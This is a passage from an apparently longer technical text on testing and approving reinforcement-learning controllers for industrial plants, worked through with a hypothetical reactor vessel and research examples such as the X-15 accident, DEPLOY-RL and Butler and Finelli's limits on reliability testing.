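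Until then the MH-96 had worked very well. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reports that pilots generally rated the plane that used it as high as the two planes with fixed gains, or higher. The difference was most noticeable during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. Supporters of online learning hope for this kind of benefit.

On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control at 85,000 feet. The heading began to drift and was 15 degrees off when the plane peaked at 266,000 feet. The plane then went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but he was upside down in a steep dive, and the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery.

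Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, assuming that the electrical fault made one control surface 80% less effective. The simulated plane drifted off its heading and entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce an excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre early in the real flight, or Adams's recovery from the spin. It shows that such a fault could have caused most of the flight's events, but the 80% loss remains a guess. The researchers' claim that a modern adaptive controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely depends on the same simulation.

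*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives much more weight to the rest of the aircraft. It describes failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that also affected the pilot's decisions, as well as oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of future pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Both recommendations concern how the plane came to be pointing the wrong way. On this evidence, the adaptive controller contributed most clearly by blocking recovery from a dive that other failures had done much to cause.

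A similar problem could arise in the vessel if the coolant valve stuck halfway. The updates would push the policy to command larger and larger openings, because each command would have less effect than before. When the valve came free, the policy would overcool the vessel and let unreacted feed build up.

### Rare events and forgetting

A stuck valve is also rare, and a program that learns from operation gets almost no practice with rare events. The vessel's controller makes about a million decisions in two years. If the cooling-water pump fails once in that time, for half an hour, the controller makes only 30 of those decisions during the failure. In a simulator, the program can practice on thousands of pump failures in a day.

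Worse, online learning can erase what the controller learned in the simulator. Updates made during normal operation can make the network worse at handling a pump failure, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The vessel's records would not show this while the pump is working. Engineers can reduce the risk by mixing stored examples of old failures into each update, and they can rerun the failure tests on a copy of the current policy. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Engineers let the controller learn so that it could adapt to the fouling, but an old controller might keep updating and still fail to adapt.

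### A data centre that explored within limits

Lazic and colleagues had a real success with learning on live equipment. They controlled the air on the server floor of a large Google data centre, with dozens of cooling units that each had a fan and a water valve. Their program began with a model that predicted no change at all, whatever the fans and valves did. For about three hours it moved each fan and valve at random, according to the rule

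new setting = old setting + v, with v drawn evenly between −Δ and Δ

The program kept every setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The limit Δ also prevented sudden changes, which can wear out hardware. The program fitted a linear model of temperatures and air pressures to these data, then used model-predictive control to choose new settings every 30 seconds.

The team tested whether the random movements mattered by comparing models learned from three datasets. Each controller ran for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use and cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target.

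| Data used to learn the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random movements within limits | 110.2 |
| One week of records from the existing PID controllers | 117.9 |
| Three hours under a controller that treated its latest model as true | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration, but the PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature. A model trained on those records could therefore learn that fixed relationship instead of the effect of the valves. The models ranked the same at high and low server loads, and with cooler and warmer water. Before the adjustment for temperature, pressure and conditions, though, the first two models cost almost the same (115.9 and 116.6).

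The new controller's average cost was 116.7, compared with 142.2 for the PID controllers, although PID was cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the water was cool. Lazic and colleagues estimated a potential saving of about 9% of the server floor's cooling costs. They had compared one day of their controller with one week of PID, and said that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

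The design avoided several of the problems described above, partly by keeping exploration brief and deliberate. Afterwards, the program updated its model only when its prediction error was more than twice the usual size, so that steady-state data would not outweigh what it had already learned. The team noted that drift and rare conditions might call for more exploration in a long-running system, but did not study this. Their result is therefore better evidence for a short, limited period of learning on the plant than for continuous learning.

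It also depends on a range of settings that is safe under nearly all conditions, but the vessel's valve has no such range over most of its travel.

### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a ceiling on expected violations into the training problem itself. The formal version, a constrained Markov decision process, is to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

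where r is the reward, c a cost for unsafe conditions and d the allowance. Such a ceiling permits individual violations even by the finished policy, and during learning the protection is weaker still. The condition describes the policy that training should end with, and the program discovers that an earlier policy breaks it by running that policy.

A common method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight λ, which the program adjusts as it goes:

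λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the cost measured in recent runs, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Park uses η = 0.0005. If recent runs exceed the allowance by 0.5, λ needs 4,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1, and violations continue during those updates. A larger η would help, but λ would still rise only after runs had exceeded the allowance.

The definition of the cost also matters. One of Park's costs is the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding minus its limit of 344 °C, which is negative whenever the reactor is safe. If the formula is taken literally and the discount factor is ignored, ten minutes at 10 degrees below the limit cancel one minute at 100 degrees above it. Counting only the excess above the limit prevents this. If the allowance is also zero, a policy that meets the condition has no chance of a violation. But training only approaches such a policy, and no finite number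 of runs without a violation can confirm that training has reached it.

In Park's simulation, the violation rate at the start of training was 45%. First teaching the policy to imitate a PID controller reduced this to 3%. If 3% of the control decisions for the vessel broke a limit, there would be 43 violations a day. Park's final training stage adds a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

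### Which arrangement suits which plant

Training the policy in a simulator and then freezing it is better when the simulator is accurate, especially for dangerous conditions, and the plant changes either slowly or in ways the policy can detect from its inputs. If the vessel's owner has such a simulator, it makes sense to start with this approach.

If there is no good simulator, it may be better to train the policy on plant records and then freeze it. This suits a plant whose operators have already tried a wide range of actions and whose owner wants a moderate improvement on what they do. A long record of steady PID control is much less useful, as the data centre example showed. The owner could add to such a record with a few hours of planned valve movements, with an operator watching and limits set beforehand.

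Retraining in batches makes sense if the plant changes over months and engineers can test a new version in days or weeks. If fouling raises the vessel's temperature by 3 kelvin a year and the owner will accept a rise of 1 kelvin, a new version every four months is enough. For most slow fouling and ageing, batch retraining gives the main benefit of online learning while keeping each policy fixed long enough to test.

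Online learning is the better choice only when three conditions hold. The plant must change faster than engineers can test new versions of the controller. Ordinary operation, or exploration the plant can tolerate, must keep providing informative data. Separate equipment must keep the effects of any action the policy might learn acceptable. The vessel's owner could perhaps meet these conditions by letting a learning program adjust the valve by a point or two around the setting chosen by a PID loop. If the program controlled the valve's full range, it would not meet the third condition.

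## Setting the pass mark and searching for failures in simulation

Suppose the vessel's owner has trained a policy in a simulator and frozen it. Before the policy moves the real valve, the owner has to decide what it must achieve and under which conditions. The owner should set this standard before running the tests, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a standard that those results meet.

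### Fixing the version and the operating envelope

Training produces many versions of a policy, and the version tested has to be the one that will run. Tunkle and colleagues, whose controller got worse late in training, saved the network each time its average reward reached a new high and tested the best one. The vessel's owner can record a hash of the chosen file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes.

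The controller also includes software that scales the measurements before they reach the network and limits how fast the valve may move in response to the network's output, so the record has to cover that software too. Timing also matters. The microreactor controller takes the power measured one step earlier as an input and relies on each step lasting exactly one second, a condition that Tunkle and colleagues do not expect to hold in a real reactor.

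In *Testing and Demonstration of Machine Learning Algorithms for Secure Remote Control*, El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen (2025) describe training networks on recorded examples to predict control-rod positions for a simulated microreactor. The networks predicted the positions very accurately but controlled the simulated reactor poorly when run in a programmable logic controller, the type of computer that runs much industrial equipment. The team switched to reinforcement learning. A prediction test supplies the correct inputs at every step, but in operation each error changes the reactor's state and so the next inputs. The vessel's policy therefore needs tests in which its own actions determine its next inputs, preferably on the hardware that will run it.

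The operating envelope is the stated range of plant conditions, disturbances and faults for which the controller is claimed to work. For the vessel it might include:

- cooling water between 5 and 25 °C
- a jacket that has lost up to 15% of its heat transfer through fouling
- normal variation in the feed
- a coolant valve that sticks for up to two minutes
- the loss of one of two coolant pumps

A conventional controller could handle start-up and shutdown, which would stay outside the envelope. A narrower envelope is easier to test, but something must then detect when the vessel has left it and hand over control.

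### From an accident target to a pass mark

The next step is to list what could go wrong inside the envelope. The policy could let the vessel overheat, or overcool it so that unreacted feed builds up. A faulty thermometer could cause either failure.

Suppose that the owner accepts at most one accident in 10,000 years and that the trip fails 1 time in 1,000. The rough formula for accidents then gives

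demands per year ≤ 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1

so the controller may cause at most one demand in ten years. With 1,095 eight-hour shifts in a year, that is about one demand in 11,000 shifts.

This figure is the maximum for demands from all causes combined. If pump failures and other faults would cause 0.04 demands a year under any controller, the policy may add only 0.06. The calculation also assumes that the trip fails independently of whatever caused the demand. If the policy and the trip read the same thermometer, a stuck reading could cause the overheating and also keep the trip from activating.

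Overcooling needs a stricter limit because the trip may not be able to stop the runaway that follows. With several hazards, the condition becomes

f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … ≤ 0.0001

where f is how often a hazard occurs in a year and p is the chance that protection fails to stop it. Suppose the owner gives half the target to ordinary overheating and half to overcooling. Ordinary overheating may then cause 0.05 demands a year. If the trip is useless against a large build-up of feed, p is 1 and such a build-up may happen only once in 20,000 years. No realistic set of simulations would make that figure credible. The owner would do better to add separate protection, such as a device that stops the feed when the vessel has been too cold for several minutes.

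The pass mark cannot come from the reward that trained the policy. Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, trained controllers to raise the water level in a simulated reactor's pressuriser, the tank that regulates coolant pressure. When they raised the weight on the undershoot penalty from 0 to 20, the measure of undershoot fell from 4.06 to 2.90, but the mean squared error rose from 50.7 to 88.4. The weights determine how the controller trades undershoot against error, but not how much undershoot the plant can tolerate.

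The owner also needs to set a minimum for performance, because a policy could otherwise avoid demands by running the vessel so cold that it makes little product. Matching a well-tuned PID loop would be a reasonable minimum, since the owner could use that loop instead.

### Fixed lists of scenarios

The simplest test runs the controller through a fixed list of scenarios with limits for each. Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, did this for a learned controller that sets the steam valve of a simulated nuclear plant as electricity demand changes. They used eight ten-minute scenarios, including a slow ramp, a sudden step of 24 megawatts from a starting output of 600, noisy sensors, drifting plant parameters and a series of faults. Each controller gets one run per scenario, and nothing is random, including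 the sensor noise, which is a fixed pair of sine waves.

A controller must meet all of these limits in every scenario:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Time outside the safe limits for fuel temperature, turbine speed and grid frequency | None |
| Severity score, which combines frequency error, valve movement, valve reversals and turbine overshoot | At most 1.00 |
| Load-following index, where 1 is perfect tracking | At least 0.90 |
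| Turbine overshoot | At most 5% |

To pass, a controller also needs an average overall score of at least 0.90. Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller passed, while a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller failed in some of the most severe scenarios. An optimisation program had tuned both conventional controllers on a fixed set of scenarios, so they were stronger baselines than the untuned controllers common in such comparisons.

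Anyone with the files can repeat these runs and get the same result, which makes the evidence easy to audit. But repeating a run removes doubt only about that run. A controller that copes with a step of 24 megawatts may still fail at 30, so repeating the runs does not show safety "beyond any statistical doubt", which is what Ibrahim and Lim want such a protocol to do.

The test was also easier than it looks. The learned controller had trained on ramps, noise, drifting parameters and faults like those on the list. Ibrahim and Lim also set the effect of temperature on the nuclear reaction to zero in the simulator to isolate the controller's behaviour, and they plan to restore it. If the vessel's simulator ignored the effect of temperature on its reaction, it would leave out the feedback that causes a runaway.

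In a supplementary check with three random seeds, the learned controller's overall score averaged about 0.95 at full power and 0.78 at 80% power. The score at 80% power is below the framework's minimum of 0.90, yet Ibrahim and Lim conclude that the controller passed at both levels. Although they exclude this check from their licensing evidence, a reviewer would want an explanation because plants do run at 80% power.

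Tunkle and colleagues trained all their learned controllers on one 200-second power profile, which went from 100% down to 55% and back up to 80%. They then tested conditions beyond that profile, including steeper ramps, a descent to 30% power and a 20,000-second run in which xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had time to build up. The controllers turn eight drums around the reactor core to adjust its power. Some versions moved the drums together and others separately. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of full power, for the two controllers compared earlier and three others.

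| Controller | 200-second test | 20,000-second test |
|---|---|---|
| PID, all drums together | 0.37 | 0.0064 |
| One network, all drums together | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| One network, a separate speed for each drum | 0.13 | 2.22 |
| The same, with a training penalty for unequal movement | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| A shared policy, with one copy for each drum | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The network with separate drum speeds had the lowest error on the short test and the highest on the long one. The average error of 0.68 is also misleading. That controller's total error was 1,057, which divided by 0.68 gives about 1,550 seconds, so its run evidently ended less than a tenth of the way through the 20,000-second test. A pass mark based on average error alone would rank it above a controller that completed the test. For the vessel, a run that ends early has to count as a failure, and some runs must last long enough for feed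 to build up.

### Random sampling and directed search

A fixed list of test scenarios includes only those that somebody thought of. With random sampling, engineers give each disturbance a probability, and the computer draws a new combination for each run. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate under those probabilities.

Tunkle and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding random noise to the power readings and repeating each noise level 50 times. Once the noise was high enough, the learned controllers had smaller errors than PID. But the readings were unfiltered. A real plant would probably filter them, so PID might do better in practice.

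When failures are rare, nearly all randomly sampled runs are uneventful. A policy exactly at the vessel's pass mark would cause, on average, less than one demand in 10,000 simulated shifts. A validation in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) required at least 145,087 runs to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 99.9999% confidence. At one second per run, that would take about 40 hours, but the detailed plant simulators mentioned earlier are far slower.

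Directed search looks for failures deliberately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use reinforcement learning for this. The learning program controls the disturbances, and the controller under test stays fixed. For the vessel, the program would choose the change in cooling-water temperature and the sensor error for each simulated minute. The simulator would apply them, let the policy respond, and return the probability of those disturbances and whether the temperature had reached the trip's limit. The program would learn from many such runs which disturbances lead to a demand.

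The program's reward makes it look for likely failures as well as severe ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard form, which can be written as

total reward = Σₜ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state, and d is zero if the run reaches a failure and otherwise measures how far the run stayed from failure. Adding the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the sequence with the highest total among those that cause a failure is the most probable.

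Suppose each minute's disturbance follows a normal distribution. A single disturbance of six standard deviations lowers the total by 6²/2 = 18, while ten in a row of one standard deviation lower it by only 10/2 = 5. If both sequences end in a demand, the program ranks the ten small disturbances higher, because their probability density is about 440,000 times as high. An engineer writing scenarios by hand would be more likely to think of the single large one.

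Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the FAA was developing it. They searched for near collisions between two or three aircraft and gave the results to the developers. They also ran the new system alongside its predecessor to find encounters in which only the new one failed. The vessel's owner could compare the policy with a PID loop in the same way to find where switching to the policy would make the vessel less safe.

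The failures that a directed search finds cannot be counted as a failure rate, because the program chose those runs for their chance of failing. Suppose that a certain warm spell in the cooling water affects 1 shift in 10,000, but the search includes it in half its runs. If the policy fails in 80% of the runs with a warm spell and in no others, 40% of the search's runs fail. In operation, the rate would be

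0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 per shift

or about 0.09 demands a year, which is just within the pass mark.

Importance sampling makes this correction in general. If engineers draw N scenarios from a known distribution q in place of the real distribution p, they can estimate the failure rate as

(1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

The warm-spell runs would each get a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The correction works only if q gives some probability to every way of failing. If a sticking valve could also cause a demand but the search never included one, the estimate would omit those failures regardless of the weights. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for individual failures tend to settle on one and leave the rest unexplored.

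Some methods aim both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur, including the one described in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). Another, subset simulation, splits a rare event into more common steps. For the vessel, engineers would find the temperature that 10% of simulated shifts exceed, generate more shifts that exceed it, find the temperature that 10% of the new ones exceed, and continue up to the trip's limit. With 1,000 runs per step, four steps would reach a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, in only 4,000 runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing for automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar methods but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables.

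A directed search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. It is most useful early, while engineers can still correct the failures it finds. They can then estimate the failure rate with random or properly weighted runs.

### When the simulator and the plant differ

These tests measure how the policy would perform in a vessel that behaves like the simulator. A small difference between the simulator and the real vessel can determine whether the controller works, even if it is hard to see in ordinary records.

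Take the simple model used earlier, in which x is the temperature above target and u the extra valve opening:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05 xₜ − b uₜ

Suppose the policy sets u = 2x. In the simulator, where b = 0.05, a deviation shrinks by 5% a minute. If fouling has reduced b to 0.02 in the real vessel, a deviation there grows by 1% a minute. A deviation of 1 kelvin becomes 0.95 kelvin after a minute in the simulator and 1.01 kelvin in the vessel. The 0.06 kelvin difference is easy to miss among random fluctuations of 0.2 kelvin. But after four hours, the deviation has vanished in the simulator and grown to about 11 kelvin in the vessel.

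Checking the simulator's predictions one minute ahead is therefore not enough. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated paper machine with production records they had set aside. They checked the spread of the values, how each value depended on earlier ones, and the response to a sudden change in a control setting. The last check is especially useful for the vessel because it shows the valve's effect directly. But most records come from normal operation, so they offer little evidence of the simulator's accuracy near the trip's limit, where accuracy matters most.

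A simulator can also leave out an effect altogether. Tunkle and colleagues treated the reactor core as a single point, so when their network turned some drums inwards and others outwards, the effects cancelled out. In a real core, this could make the power distribution dangerously uneven. The controller scored well on the short test partly because the simulator could not represent this danger. According to the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, the technique needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions before anyone uses it.

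Engineers can prepare for some of the gap by randomising the simulator. At the start of each training run, they draw new values for uncertain properties such as heat transfer, valve strength and sensor delay. Training then searches for the policy that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the randomly drawn properties and J is the expected total reward in a vessel that has them. A policy trained this way cannot rely on one exact valve strength. Randomising the tests as well shows how quickly performance falls as the vessel departs from its design.

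The method helps only if the real vessel resembles some of the simulated ones. If the simulator has no equation for the build-up of unreacted feed, varying its parameters will not reproduce that build-up. Parameter ranges that are too narrow leave out the real vessel, while very wide ranges can make the policy too cautious everywhere.

Averages over random vessels can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the policy causes a demand every day in 1% of the simulated vessels and never in the others. The average is 3.65 demands a year, but no vessel has that rate. The owner has one vessel and needs to know whether it could be among the 1%. It is better to report results separately for each set of vessel properties. Ibrahim and Lim plan something similar, with fixed sweeps of the plant's parameters and a table of the worst results.

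### Approving, rejecting or abstaining

Jang and colleagues developed DEPLOY-RL to turn test results into one of three decisions for the owner: approve the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller.

The process begins with what they call a deployment contract. It specifies how likely each set of operating conditions is, the highest acceptable probability of failure (ε, 5% in their experiments), the permitted risk of a wrong approval (α, 10%), and the fallback controller. They use a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. The contract is more precise than a plain operating envelope, which gives the limits but not how often each condition occurs.

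Each simulated run receives a score of

1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

and fails if the score is below 0.8. Jang and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. If the other two terms were zero, a run could violate limits 30% of the time and still score 0.85. The vessel's owner would need a stricter definition, under which any run that reaches the trip's limit fails.

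DEPLOY-RL then searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and those it cannot. A statistical model estimates the score μ for each set of conditions x, with an uncertainty σ. The program next simulates the conditions with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The terms favour conditions that are close to the boundary, conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and conditions that are likely under the contract. The weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search, so the search starts broad and later concentrates on what matters for the decision. A neural network then predicts the risk p̂ from a summary of the results.

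That prediction may be too low, so the method corrects it using other policies whose safety is known. In the experiments there were about 500, from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. The researchers labelled a policy unsafe, y = 1, if it failed in more than 5% of fresh scenarios drawn from the contract, and safe, y = 0, otherwise. Each policy then received an error score

s = max(0, y − p̂)

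which is above zero only when the network underestimated the risk of an unsafe policy. The correction q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, so about 90% of the policies have an error no larger than q. This technique is called conformal calibration. The decision rule is:

- approve if p̂ + q ≤ 5%
- reject if p̂ > 5%
- abstain otherwise

With q = 2%, for example, the rule would approve a policy with a predicted risk of 1%, abstain at 4% and reject at 8%.

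The guarantee holds because any unsafe policy that is approved has an error score above q. Approval requires p̂ ≤ 0.05 − q, and an unsafe policy's error score is 1 − p̂, so an approved one scores at least 0.95 + q. A new policy from the same population has at most a 10% chance of an error score above q, so it has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved.

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on the simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. It reached a decision on 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Its advantage was smaller in a second comparison, against a boundary-search method that the main comparison did not include. With both methods adjusted to decide 85% of cases, the false approval rate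 was 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for the other method. Without the option to abstain, DEPLOY-RL's rate rose to 16.4%.

The boundary search took an average of 152 simulated runs, excluding calibration. Jang and colleagues consider at least 500 scenarios per policy enough to keep errors in the labels small, which means at least 250,000 runs for 500 policies.

Also, the proven limit of 10% applies to policies that are both approved and unsafe, as a share of all policies, while the measured 4.4% is a share of approved policies only. If the rule approved half of all policies, the guarantee would allow up to 20% of those to be unsafe. If only 8% of all policies were unsafe, approving every policy would satisfy the guarantee.

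Because the guarantee averages over a population, it does not give the probability that the vessel's particular policy is unsafe. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new policy and the calibration policies is equally likely. Jang and colleagues state that selection bias and non-stationary training, where the training process changes over time, violate this assumption. An owner who trains 20 policies and submits the best one introduces selection bias. A controller that learns online has a more basic problem, since each new policy depends on the previous one and on the plant's latest data, so the calibration policies are no longer a fair sample of the policies that will run.

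The guarantee also holds only in simulation and under the contract's conditions. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, false approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and using shadow mode, in which the controller runs on live measurements without acting, before relying on an approval.

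The vessel's owner could adopt the three outcomes but not the 5% limit. A run in the paper-machine experiments lasts 480 minutes, the same as one of the vessel's shifts. If the trip had to act in 5% of shifts, it would act about 55 times a year, roughly 550 times as often as the pass mark allows.

Under a sensible rule for the vessel, the owner would approve the policy for a supervised trial only if the estimated demand rate stays below the pass mark with some margin for the gap between the simulator and the plant. The owner would reject the policy if the search finds a likely sequence of events leading to a demand, and keep the PID loop if the evidence is insufficient to decide. If engineers retrain the policy to remove a failure, they can use the old scenarios to confirm that the repair worked, but they need fresh ones for an unbiased estimate of how often the new version fails.

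## How much trouble-free running proves

If the frozen policy passes every test run, the failure rate the owner can claim depends on the number of runs. The calculation is the same for simulated and real shifts.

### Counting trials

Let p be the chance that an eight-hour shift includes a demand on the trip. If p is the same in every shift and the shifts are independent, the chance of getting through n shifts without a demand is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test gives confidence C when a policy as bad as p would have a chance of only 1 − C of passing it:

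(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the owner needs 2,995 failure-free shifts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up). Claiming one below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000. For a small failure probability p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of shifts needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this approximation to a failure probability of 1 in a billion, which takes 3 billion samples.

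The 95% confidence level means that a policy that fails 1 shift in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how good such policies usually are.

These numbers are far larger than those in most tests of learned controllers. Jang and colleagues consider 500 scenarios per policy enough. For the vessel, 500 scenarios without a failure would put the failure probability below 0.6%, which could still mean six or seven demands a year.

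GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for a controller whose supplier will not reveal the network. The buyer only needs to send the controller measurements and receive its actions. A run fails if the controller exceeds its safety allowance or does not complete the task, so it cannot pass by ending its runs early. The test tolerates some failures. With k failures in N runs, the upper limit on the failure probability at confidence C is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 1 − C. A 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45 runs with no failures or 77 with one.

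GS and colleagues restart the simulator from a fresh random state for each run so that the runs are independent. The vessel's 480 decisions in a shift do not count as 480 independent trials, because the temperature in one minute largely determines the temperature in the next.

### Counting years

In a running plant it is more natural to count time. If demands arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so after T years without a demand the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about

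3/T

The vessel's accident target limits it to 0.1 demands a year. Showing that it meets this limit therefore takes about 30 trouble-free plant-years. One vessel could accumulate these in 30 years, or 30 vessels could do so in one year if they all run the same policy under similar conditions.

A single demand changes the figure considerably. The bound is then the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one demand is 5%:

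e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05

This gives λ = 4.74/T.

| Demands seen | Upper bound after 30 years | Years needed to support 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 30 |
| One | 0.16 | 47 |
| Two | 0.21 | 63 |

A good policy can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true demand rate is 0.05 a year, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of running for 30 years without a demand. At 0.01 a year, the chance is 74%.

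The owner also cannot simply extend the test after each demand until the bound looks acceptable, because that gives a bad policy several chances to pass. "Anytime-valid" bounds hold however often someone checks the results and whenever the test stops. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, they need only modestly more samples.

### When the policy changes during the count

Now suppose that the owner replaces the policy every month and that no evidence carries over from one version to the next. Each version runs for a twelfth of a year, so a trouble-free month supports a bound of only

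3 / (1/12) = 36 demands a year

which is 360 times the limit. With a trip that fails 1 time in 1,000, 36 demands a year would cause an accident about every 28 years, and the target is one in 10,000 years. To count the earlier months as well, the owner would need a separate argument about how closely the versions resemble each other.

With a continuously changing policy, each shift has its own failure probability. Writing pᵢ for the probability in shift i, given that the earlier shifts passed, the chance of n clean shifts is

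(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ if the trials are independent and each has the same failure probability p. Neither condition holds when the controller learns online, because what happens in one shift changes the policy that runs the next.

If the demand rate λ(t) varies over time, the chance of no demand in T years is exp(−∫λ(t)dt), so T clean years still bound the average rate over that period but not the present rate. Thirty trouble-free years are compatible with a policy that caused no demands until last month and now causes 36 a year.

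Butler and Finelli note in a footnote to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that if the failure probability varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. In newer work on control, *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) counts violations in simulated scenarios to bound the violation probability, and explicitly assumes that nobody used those scenarios to design or adapt the controller. A frozen policy meets this condition if the scenarios are fresh, but an online learner breaks it whenever it updates on the data meant to test it.

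*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) offers a partial remedy for changing conditions. Its method starts new tests at regular intervals, so the safety margin it certifies can be based on recent observations, and it uses the most cautious margin until a test succeeds. This can work when every minute of operation provides data on the quantity being tested. Demands are too rare for this, because a one-month window with no demands gives an upper bound of 36 demands a year, however often the tests restart.

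Fouling can also change the demand rate of a frozen policy, so its oldest clean years may no longer count.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a much stricter requirement than the vessel's 0.1 demands a year, with software allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

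Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to data from six programs and calculated how long the last bug that needed fixing would take to appear. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another approach is to write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1 input in a million, and do so independently, two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The vessel's owner would face the same problem with three networks trained in the same simulator, because all three could learn the simulator's errors.

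Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour. The vessel's limit of 0.1 demands a year is about 1 in 90,000 per hour, which is well above that threshold, so their argument that ultrareliability cannot be tested does not apply to it. The limit for dangerous overcooling, once in 20,000 years, is about 1 in 175 million per hour, which is below the threshold. Testing would need 60,000 trouble-free years to support it.

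Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. Someone with no prior knowledge of the failure rate who has seen t₀ hours of failure-free operation should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Showing that a program has an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires observing it for a billion hours without a failure.

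The observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a favourable belief, but testing then contributes little to it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That person has to start out more or less believing the million-hour figure.

They doubt that other evidence can usually justify such a belief. If a supplier's last eight controllers all met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will do so is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That is useful, but far too low to support an extreme claim.

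There is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time without failures. Retraining a network raises the same problem.

### Simulated years

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives inputs slowly, and that testers can run much faster than real time, may be testable even at extreme levels of reliability. They set this exception aside because flight controls and similar systems don't meet its conditions. The vessel does, as its policy acts only once a minute and can be tested in simulation. If a simulated shift takes one second, 30 plant-years take about nine hours. The 60,000 years needed for overcooling take about two years on one processor, or about a week on 100.

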